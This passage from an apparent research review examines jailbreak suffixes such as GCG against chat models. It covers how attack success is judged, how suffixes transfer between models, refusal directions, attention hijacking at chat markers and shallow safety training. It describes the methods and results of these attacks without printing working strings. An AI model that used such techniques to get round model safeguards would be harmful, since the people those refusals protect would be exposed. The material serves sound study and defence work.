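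*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the rule on GCG. It scored the same replies in eight automatic ways and compared the scores with one researcher's labels. For Llama-2, phrase matching gave a success rate of 6.7 per cent, against 4.2 per cent by the human labels, so the choice of judge alone can raise the reported rate by more than half. In one case, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and pointed out that it was false. In another, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. Both success rates are low partly because the team ran a much smaller search than the original, so they are no guide to how well GCG works.

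The error can be far larger for other jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that attacks that use languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0 per cent under keyword matching and 2.7 per cent under a stricter evaluator. When Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic evaluators with human ratings of 17 jailbreak methods, phrase matching overestimated success the most, by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make the model's answers worse, so a rule that checks only for refusals tends to give the highest scores to the jailbreaks that produce the least useful answers.

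Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 replies. Phrase matching agreed with the majority label only 56.0 per cent of the time and counted 64.2 per cent of the harmless replies as successful attacks. This probably exaggerates the problem, since 100 of the 300 examples were benign ones added to test the judges, and a helpful answer to an innocent question contains no refusal.

Phrase matching is also sensitive to where a reply is cut off. Mazeika and colleagues, who included Zou, found that changing the length of the replies could shift the measured success rate by up to 30 per cent. When a language model judges the replies instead, the choice of evaluator still matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that even evaluators sharing the same underlying model differ substantially in how well they agree with human labels.

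Later studies of GCG on Llama-2 found success rates well below the original 56 per cent for individual suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues obtained 31.8 per cent with a trained classifier and a different set of behaviours, and Chao and colleagues obtained 3 per cent. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder behaviours and a more conservative judge, but no experiment has measured the two effects separately. Llama-2 was still vulnerable to another attack, which combined a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search and succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the same behaviours and with the same judge.

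The original figure of 84 per cent may therefore well be too high. This matters little for the argument against the strong breadth hypothesis, because a suffix that actually worked on half as many requests would still be an easy and repeatable exploit.

### Why earlier searches had failed

A month before GCG appeared, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two existing search methods could make models produce toxic words. When the attacker's text came after the question, the better method succeeded 61 per cent of the time on a LLaMA model without safety training, but only 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna. The lower rate on Vicuna could have meant that safety training worked, or that the searches were too weak to find attacks that existed.

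To decide between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues tested the methods on problems they knew had solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, a language model nearly always predicts "Obama", but a few preceding contexts make it predict a closing bracket instead. The researchers found such contexts for GPT-2, an older and smaller model, by brute force, then tested whether each search method could find one. The better method solved 11.1 per cent of the problems, and only 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. Attacks through images, where the search can follow the gradient smoothly, succeeded every time on the tested models that accept both images and text. The researchers conjectured that a better search over text would also succeed.

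GCG confirmed the conjecture, but its better search was only part of the reason. AutoPrompt, an older method, also reached a 98 per cent success rate on Vicuna when Zou and colleagues used it with their affirmative objective and optimised over many requests. It reached only 25 per cent when the target was an exact string. Much of the earlier difficulty on Vicuna may therefore have come from requiring particular words when agreement was enough. The improved search mattered much more on Llama-2.

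Zou and colleagues also note that most earlier attacks on text models targeted classifiers, where a changed label counts as an error only if the altered text keeps its original meaning. Researchers therefore had little interest in gibberish. With a chat model, a harmful answer to a harmful request is unacceptable whatever text is added to the request, so the attacker can add anything.

The researchers concluded from these results that safety training mostly prepares models for people who try to trick them by hand, and they suspected that automated attacks would make many such protections inadequate. They noted that developers of image classifiers almost never use the best defences against adversarial examples, which require a lot of computation, reduce ordinary accuracy and cover only narrow kinds of attack. They therefore recommended looking for alternatives to "posthoc 'repair'" of models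 already capable of producing harmful content. They did not claim that broader pretraining would have helped or failed to help, and they left open whether developers could prevent the behaviour by changing pretraining.

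## Do suffixes found on one model work on others?

In the white-box tests, the researchers searched for a separate suffix for each model, so each suffix could have exploited an accident of that model's training. A flaw shared by several separately trained models is harder to dismiss as an accident and suggests a common cause. One candidate is pretraining data, since developers collect much of it from the same public web. Transfer could therefore link suffixes to broad pretraining, which success on a single model can't do.

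Suffixes may also transfer because chat models have similar architectures and similar safety training, or because some models learned partly from another model's replies. Research on image classifiers gives some reason to suspect shared training data. As *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help with ordinary inputs but that an attacker can easily alter.

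### The 2023 transfer tests

Zou and colleagues used GCG to build three suffixes, each on 25 harmful requests. Two came from searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third from a search that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 other requests to five commercial models whose weights they could not see. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

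| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix built on Vicuna (the better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
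| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Up to four attempts per request | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

For the bottom row, the researchers tried each of the three suffixes and the joined version, and counted a request as a success if any of the four worked. This is a reasonable measure of the danger, since an attacker can easily try four strings, but it overstates how often a single string works. No single short suffix worked on as many as half of the requests to any of these models. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer input and returned a request for clarification.

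The suffixes also tended to work on the same requests. In the GPT-4 column, the three suffixes had success rates of 34.5, 29.1 and 24.2 per cent. If their successes had been independent, at least one suffix would have worked on about 65 per cent of requests. The actual figure was 46.9 per cent, even with a fourth attempt. Success therefore depended partly on the request, and GPT-4 may already have been close to answering some of them.

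PaLM-2's replies varied between attempts, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of the replies they checked complied, which raises the measured success rate. Claude 2's success rate of 2.1 per cent represents eight requests out of 388, and a content filter may have stopped some attacks before they reached the model.

### Was the source a copy of the target?

Zou and colleagues pointed out a confound in their own results. Vicuna was trained partly on outputs from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so it is partly a copy of one of the models they attacked. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and a distilled copy, meaning one trained on its outputs, than between independent models. The researchers had a good copy of GPT-3.5 to develop attacks on but none of Claude 2, which may explain why GPT-3.5 looks weak and Claude 2 looks strong.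 They proposed building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rose.

Their table only partly supports this explanation. The better Vicuna suffix worked about as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. It also worked nearly as often on Google's PaLM-2, though under the more generous scoring. Vicuna had not been trained on PaLM-2's outputs. Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer may be normal among "language models trained on any similar sources". This is the closest they came to attributing transfer to pretraining, and they did not test it.

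Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran something close to the proposed test on open models. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In each of three pairs, the teacher and student came from different model families. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred to the teacher more often, both for a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and for new suffixes that the researchers built on the student with GCG.

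Copying therefore increases transfer, even when the student never sees the teacher refuse anything. Angell and colleagues also found, across 20 open models, that similar internal representations predict transfer. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw deeper than safety training that generalises badly. The copying experiment suggests that the relevant similarity extends beyond refusals, but it does not show that this similarity comes from pretraining, because a single pass of fine-tuning was enough to increase it.

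Copying doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) built suffixes on Vicuna-13B with a newer method designed for transfer, and only 2 per cent of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5. The drop from 34.3 per cent has several possible causes, because they used different requests and had GPT-4o judge the replies, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 since 2023.

### A wider test on open models

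The most thorough challenge to the 2023 results is *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), who call a suffix a "trigger". They tested 13 open models, which developers could not have quietly patched or put behind hidden filters. They judged replies with Llama-Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, rather than by searching for refusal phrases. They reported the increase in harmful replies when they added the suffix, so that harmful replies a model already gave without it would not count towards the attack's success.

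Meade and colleagues built three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, so only the model was new. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

All three of those models had gone through preference optimisation, a type of safety training. The researchers therefore tried building suffixes on the six such models in their collection, singly and in pairs. These suffixes did not transfer consistently either. Those built on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa. Meta pretrained both on the same corpus, so if a shared corpus were enough for transfer, transfer between these two should have been among the easiest.

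However, many of these suffixes barely worked on the models they were built for. Suffixes built for Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. Two of three suffixes built on both sizes of Llama-2 at once produced no harmful replies from either. There is no reason to expect a suffix that fails on its own model to work on another, so these results are weak evidence that the two models have different flaws. Instead, GCG may often have found nothing useful within the 24 hours the researchers allowed for each search.

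Repeated searches with the same method also gave very different results. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original white-box test with phrase matching, their three suffixes for Llama-2-7B worked on an average of 38.0 per cent of new requests, and the best worked on 59.7 per cent, compared with the 84 per cent Zou and colleagues had reported. For Vicuna-7B, the average was 75.8 per cent and the best 93.3 per cent, compared with 98 per cent in the original test. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

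They claim that GCG does not reliably (in most runs) find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, and that the suffixes it finds do not consistently transfer (to most other models). They explicitly do not claim that no such suffix exists, and they say their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

### Learning to refuse and learning to resist

Meade and colleagues contrast preference optimisation with plain fine-tuning on example replies. Preference optimisation trains a model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate model that scores replies, while direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons themselves.

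The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, on ordinary conversations and replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the resulting model gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2 per cent of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0.0 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But GCG overcame its refusals within the first few steps of the search, while attacking Llama-2-7B-Chat was much slower and harder. Two other fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, one of them trained on about 2,000 safety examples, also refused most harmful requests, but GCG quickly overcame their refusals too.

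These models had identical pretraining, so the differences in robustness must come from what their developers did afterwards. Preference optimisation may explain them, but the experiment does not isolate it, because Meta's safety training also differed in its data and scale. That training made effective suffixes harder to find, but the best ones still defeated Llama-2 on most requests.

### Suffixes made for a single request

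A universal suffix can also be found by searching on a single request instead of 25 at once. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) built 50 suffixes for each model, each for a single request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests.

On Llama-2, suffixes used only on their own requests succeeded 34 per cent of the time, but the best single suffix worked on 88 per cent of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2 and 18 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of the suffixes were universal and transferable in this way, and Huang and colleagues picked the best one using the same requests on which they reported its success. But luck in that choice can't explain the whole gain on Llama-2, because with 50 requests, the luckiest of 50 equally good suffixes would typically score at most about 16 percentage points above their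 average.

Some of these suffixes also worked well on other models. On the second version of Mistral-7B, another open model, the success rate rose from 22 to 82 per cent when the researchers used the best suffix for every request instead of the one built for each request. On Vicuna it rose from 50 to 94 per cent. Success rates on Llama-2 and Llama-3 remained low. *AnchorRep* (2026) later added evidence that suffixes work across requests, reporting that a suffix built for one request worked on 93.1 per cent of attempts with other requests.

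The searches for individual requests had clearly missed better suffixes, as in the original tests on Llama-2. When Huang and colleagues repeated searches from different random starting points, the results varied considerably, though some requests also tended to produce better suffixes than others. They suspect that the strong suffixes disable refusal in general rather than elicit one particular answer.

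They also tried a different search objective. On new requests, a suffix built on Llama-3 with ordinary GCG worked 20 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 2 per cent on GPT-4o. A suffix built with the new objective worked 86 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 22 per cent on GPT-4o. The low transfer of GCG suffixes is therefore partly a limitation of GCG, and not simply a measure of how little the models have in common.

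### Why attacks on the text can transfer

Two groups had found that images optimised to jailbreak one model generally failed on others, although text suffixes sometimes transferred. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by where the attack acts. A suffix changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. Other attacks change a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input, and the same numbers can represent different things in different models. They argue that images act more like this second kind of attack in models that attach a vision component to a language model.

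Two networks that give the same output for every input are affected equally by any altered input, but they can respond differently to a change in their internal values. Suppose one network turns an input into the pair (2, 3) and outputs the first number, while another turns the same input into (3, 2) and outputs the second. Both output 2. If an attacker adds 5 to the first internal number, the first network outputs 7 and the second still outputs 2.

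Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version. Let the first network's output be *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is its representation of the input *x* and *w* is a list of weights. The second network computes the same function, but its representation is transformed by a matrix *Q*. Adding *δ* to the representation changes the first output by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · (*Qδ*), which usually differ. If the representation has *H* numbers, *Q* is a random rotation and *δ* is the best attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) times the original. For *H* = 4,096, that is about 1.2 per cent, and the second output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

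Their experiments mostly fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one under attack, or slightly less often, while changes to internal layers rarely transferred. For language models, they optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. These jailbroke the models they were built for but mostly failed on others, except where the models' representations were already closely aligned.

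The proof shows that a suffix can transfer between models that work differently inside, as long as they respond alike to the same input, but it doesn't show that separately trained language models respond alike to gibberish. Training on similar text encourages similar predictions about text, but adversarial suffixes are very different from that text. In the researchers' test of GCG suffixes on 16 vision-language models, run without images, success rates on models not used to find the suffixes ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference.

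### Relatives and strangers

Other studies also find that suffixes work better on models closely related to the source model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open chat models on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. GCG suffixes built on the original model worked significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than suffixes built on unrelated models did. The title and abstract refer to "pretrained" models, but the originals had already gone through safety training, so the fine-tuned versions could have inherited the weakness from either pretraining or safety training.

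A small amount of fine-tuning can also stop suffixes from transferring. When Du and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights in three open models, suffixes built on the original versions stopped working altogether. They designed this fine-tuning as a defence against suffixes, whereas Tan and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to attacks. Together, the results suggest that a suffix usually still works after incidental changes to a model but can depend on something that a small, deliberate change removes.

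Results are more mixed between unrelated models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a different task, where the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Success rates were roughly 25 to 36 per cent on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion weights, but below 2 per cent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By contrast, *SALSA* (2026), which draws suffixes from a learned distribution instead of using one fixed string, reports complete success on three recent open models, two of them unrelated to the source models.

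### What "universal" can fairly claim

Calling a suffix "universal" is often justified for a single model. Searches have found individual strings that work on most of the harmful requests tested, and Meade and colleagues found that suffixes for plainly fine-tuned models even worked on hate speech and other subjects absent from the search. But the claim applies only to particular suffixes, often the best of several, and it must specify the model and the set of requests. This evidence doesn't show that any one string works on chat models in general, which is why Meade and colleagues ask researchers to report how many searches they ran and to test many models.

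Pretraining could still be the cause even though suffixes transfer inconsistently, because two models may both be vulnerable to suffixes but need different strings. Similarly, KataGo's adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, although both Go engines misjudge rings of stones. Successful transfer doesn't show that pretraining is the cause either, since the models may share safety methods or have been trained on each other's replies. Researchers have to look at what a suffix changes inside a model to separate these explanations.

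## Does a suffix defeat the pretraining or the safety training?

Every suffix described so far makes a model answer requests that safety training had taught it to refuse. Someone who believes the breadth hypothesis can accept these results but deny that they concern pretraining. They could argue that suffixes break only the safety training, which is narrow and added late, because the model still interprets the request correctly and writes a fluent, relevant answer. On this view, nobody has yet tested what the model learned from broad pretraining.

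This objection narrows the strong version of the hypothesis. Chat models have exploits that are easy to find, so the defender now claims only that these exploits don't damage what the model learned in pretraining. This weaker claim is reasonable because pretraining alone was never supposed to make a model refuse anything. Testing it requires evidence about what a suffix changes inside the model.

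### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. To find the refusal direction, researchers record the activations at the last token of many harmful and many harmless prompts. They average the activations in each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

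Suppose a model has only two activations. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same direction with length 1. A prompt's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average is at 7.8 and the harmless average is at 2.8.

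A new harmful request has activations (5, 5) and a score of 7, so the model refuses. Adding a suffix changes the activations to (3, −1) and the score to 1, which is below the harmless average. The suffix has moved the activations 6 units against the refusal direction and 2 units at right angles to it, and only the first movement affects the score.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced this idea and showed that the direction controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but complied far more often when the researchers removed the direction from their activations. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. These results favour the objection, because a behaviour that depends on one direction out of thousands looks like a thin addition to the model.

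### What predicts whether a suffix works

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tested whether the push away from refusal explains why some suffixes work on many requests. For each of four chat models, the researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests and used regression to find out what predicted success.

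The table shows how much the odds of success rose when the push was one standard deviation larger and the other measurements were average. It also compares how much of the variation in success was explained by the activation measurements and by how similar in meaning the new request was to the one used in the search. The activation measurements were the request's position along the refusal direction, the push, and the movement at right angles to that direction.

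| Model | Increase in the odds of success from a larger push | Variation explained by activations | Variation explained by similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 21 times | 69% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 32 times | 50% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 37 times | 59% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.9 times | 19% | 0.8% |

If a suffix exploited something the model had learned about explosives, it should work better on other requests about explosives than on requests about fraud. Meaning had only a weak effect, which suggests that suffixes mostly don't work this way. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position along the refusal direction mattered more. The same pattern held for suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, there were too few successes to find any reliable predictor.

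A correlation does not prove that the push causes success. The researchers also reworded requests to change their position along the refusal direction. Requests further along it were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2).

These results fit Huang and colleagues' suspicion that strong suffixes disable refusal in general. But the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it could represent refusal, the harmfulness of the prompt, or both. If suffixes make the model misclassify harmful requests as harmless, the failure lies partly in pretraining, because training on varied text should teach a model to recognize what a text is about.

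### The positions just before the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect to the few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. Information reaches these markers from earlier tokens only through attention, which adds up contributions from those tokens, giving some more weight than others.

The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text after it. Blocking the path to the markers consistently made the attack fail, while blocking the path to the reply did so only occasionally. They then took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks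 then succeeded.

They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last marker. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution almost disappeared. Among 350 suffixes, those that contributed more also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer.

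Weakening this effect made the attacks much less successful. The researchers reduced the strongest 1 per cent of contributions from the user's message to the markers to a tenth of their size, without identifying which tokens were the suffix. The attack success rate fell from 60 per cent to 9 per cent on Gemma-2, 16 per cent on Qwen-2.5 and 24 per cent on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models, so these figures don't show how well the change would work against suffixes optimised to overcome it.

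It is unclear which stage of training is responsible for this weakness. The markers are part of the chat format, which belongs to later training, and the model can evidently still use the request when it writes the reply, because the reply answers the right question. This suggests a local failure at the point where the model either refuses or complies. But a network learns most of how it weighs one piece of text against another during pretraining. If it learned good general rules for this from varied data, twenty tokens of gibberish should not outweigh a plain sentence. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results can't separate these explanations, but the same experiment on a pretrained model before and after safety training could.

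### Safety training that affects only the first few words

The start of the reply matters because safety training has its main effect there. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this by comparing how the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B predicted each token of supplied harmful answers to harmful requests. The two versions' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

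A pretrained model can be made to seem safe just by starting its reply with a refusal. Pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. Starting its replies with one of five short refusals, such as "I cannot", reduced the rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent. The models had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

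Safety training can therefore make harmful answers rare just by making the model unlikely to begin them. Suppose a pretrained model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is 0.4. If training reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.0008. A suffix that restores the first probability to 0.5 brings the total back to 0.4. GCG searches for suffixes that make an affirmative opening likely, so it targets the behaviour that safety training changed most.

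The chat version of Llama-2 also gave harmful answers without any suffix. When Qi and colleagues began its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0 per cent of the time.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to safety training that rarely covers what the model should do after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises what would come next.

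To fill this gap, the researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on AdvBench and from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on their own benchmark. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful replies fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. Since the pretraining had not changed, much of the original weakness must have come from the later training. This is the best evidence for the objection, although GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests.

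Ben-Tov and colleagues found that when they supplied an affirmative opening themselves, many GCG suffixes still made a harmful answer more likely than a meaningless string did. Blocking the path from the suffix to the markers still stopped most of these attacks. A suffix can therefore affect what the model writes after the opening, even though the search only rewards the opening.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallow safety training as a known feature of current models and tries to avoid it by training a model to write an assessment before it commits to answering or refusing. The effect of this training is spread across the assessment and is greatest near the decision, rather than concentrated in the first few tokens.

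### Does the model still represent the request as harmful?

A model might represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. In that case, what it learned about harm is intact, but the representation fails to make it refuse.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations similar to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last marker before the reply, the accepted requests resembled harmless ones. The researchers obtained a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and reported that the cosine similarity between them in Llama-2 was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

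Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two represent different things. Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the request is for help baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore made the model more inclined to refuse without changing its assessment of whether the request was harmful.

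Some jailbreaks greatly reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its representation of harm. But Zhao and colleagues limit the jailbreak finding to "certain jailbreak methods". In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that only one fit this pattern. Asking the model to play a character suppressed refusal but not harmfulness. Rewording the request did the reverse, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both.

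The harmfulness signal returned while the models were writing their answers, strongly for the first two jailbreaks and moderately for the third. By then, the models had usually committed to answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides further evidence that this information persists. When the markers that open the assistant's turn were inserted partway through a reply, a simple linear classifier could use the resulting activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones.

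Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions became active together in both the prompt and the reply. This reduced the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen, with little effect on general ability. The link between representing harm and refusing was therefore weak, and modest further training could strengthen it.

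The case is less complete for suffixes. Chua and colleagues left GCG out of their analysis because earlier work had covered it, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* cites several studies in which jailbreaks made harmful prompts look more like harmless ones inside the model. It is also uncertain whether pretraining produced the representation of harm, because Zhao and colleagues studied only models that had already learned to follow instructions. The representation survives harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that it is well established but doesn't show when the model learned it.

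### Should broad pretraining have made refusal generalise?

Even if safety training is the part that fails, a critic of the breadth hypothesis can reasonably argue that broad pretraining was supposed to make later training generalise well. A model that already represents harm should need only a few examples to learn to refuse harmful requests in any form. If it learns something narrower, its pretraining has not provided the protection that the hypothesis predicts.

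Refusal of ordinary harmful requests generalises from few examples. About 2,000 were enough for one of the Llama-2 versions that Meade and colleagues tested. When someone adds gibberish to a harmful request, a human reader still understands it, but the model may stop refusing. This fits the limited version of the hypothesis and counts against a strong version in which broad pretraining protects the whole chat model.

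A defender of the pretraining claim can answer that safety training never specified the rule its developers wanted. "Refuse harmful requests" and "begin with a refusal when the prompt looks like the harmful ones in training" give the same result on nearly every training example, so training did little to favor the first. But varied pretraining was supposed to help with this problem by making better rules easier to learn than shortcuts.

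In the experiment with 256 examples, a small amount of training data that distinguished between the two rules made Llama-2 much more robust. This supports the compromise view that pretraining may make a better rule easy to teach without leading the model to find it unaided. The moderate version of the hypothesis raises the further question of whether broader pretraining makes the rule even easier to teach. These experiments can't settle this because they either kept pretraining fixed or compared models that differed in many other ways.

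### Putting safety data into pretraining

Developers can also change pretraining itself. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a web corpus. They scored passages for harmfulness with classifiers and had a language model rewrite unsafe ones with an explanation of the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into educational texts about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages.

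Before safety training, a model with ordinary pretraining completed harmful prompts 44 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a safety-pretrained model. Safety training brought both rates close to zero, but the difference returned after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

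| Pretraining data | Harmful replies after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tags as well lowered the rate to 8.4 per cent. Adding tags only during fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30 per cent, so this kind of information was more durable when it was included in pretraining.

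This weakens the claim that the fault lies entirely in safety training, because pretraining data affects how well a model's later training lasts. The second row also gives some support to the idea behind the breadth hypothesis, since removing unsafe text made the corpus narrower and the model slightly worse. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a small artificial world, in which models combined entirely safe pretraining data into unsafe behaviour. But most of the improvement in the table came from adding material that taught the model how to respond to harmful requests, which is different from making the corpus more varied.

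Maini and colleagues tested the models with plain harmful requests, so their results bear mainly on the limited version. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) later tested models of this kind against GCG. Introducing the safety measures 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, after a period on safe text only, made the models significantly more robust, but only when replies were generated with a method that, at each step, discards the half of the candidate continuations that the warning tag is most likely to follow. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference. Because the method partly filters the output, the improvement does not show that the models had learned a better rule for refusing. The comparison is also between different starting times, so it provides little evidence about whether safety pretraining helps against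 suffixes at all.

Experiments that could settle this question are rare for practical reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to pretraining data as a powerful way to control what models can and tend to do, but warns that experiments can be expensive and error-prone and that results arrive slowly. Researchers can test one prediction of the objection without training a new model. If suffixes defeat only a thin layer of refusal, they should do little damage on tasks where the model has nothing to refuse.

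## Can suffixes make a model fail at tasks it can do?

A Go engine that loses a ring of stones to the cyclic attack has failed at Go, the one task its developers trained it for. A chat model that answers a harmful request because of a suffix has failed to refuse, but it may carry out the request competently. The closer counterpart to the cyclic attack would therefore be a suffix that makes a model give wrong answers to questions it normally gets right, a failure that thin safety training could not explain.

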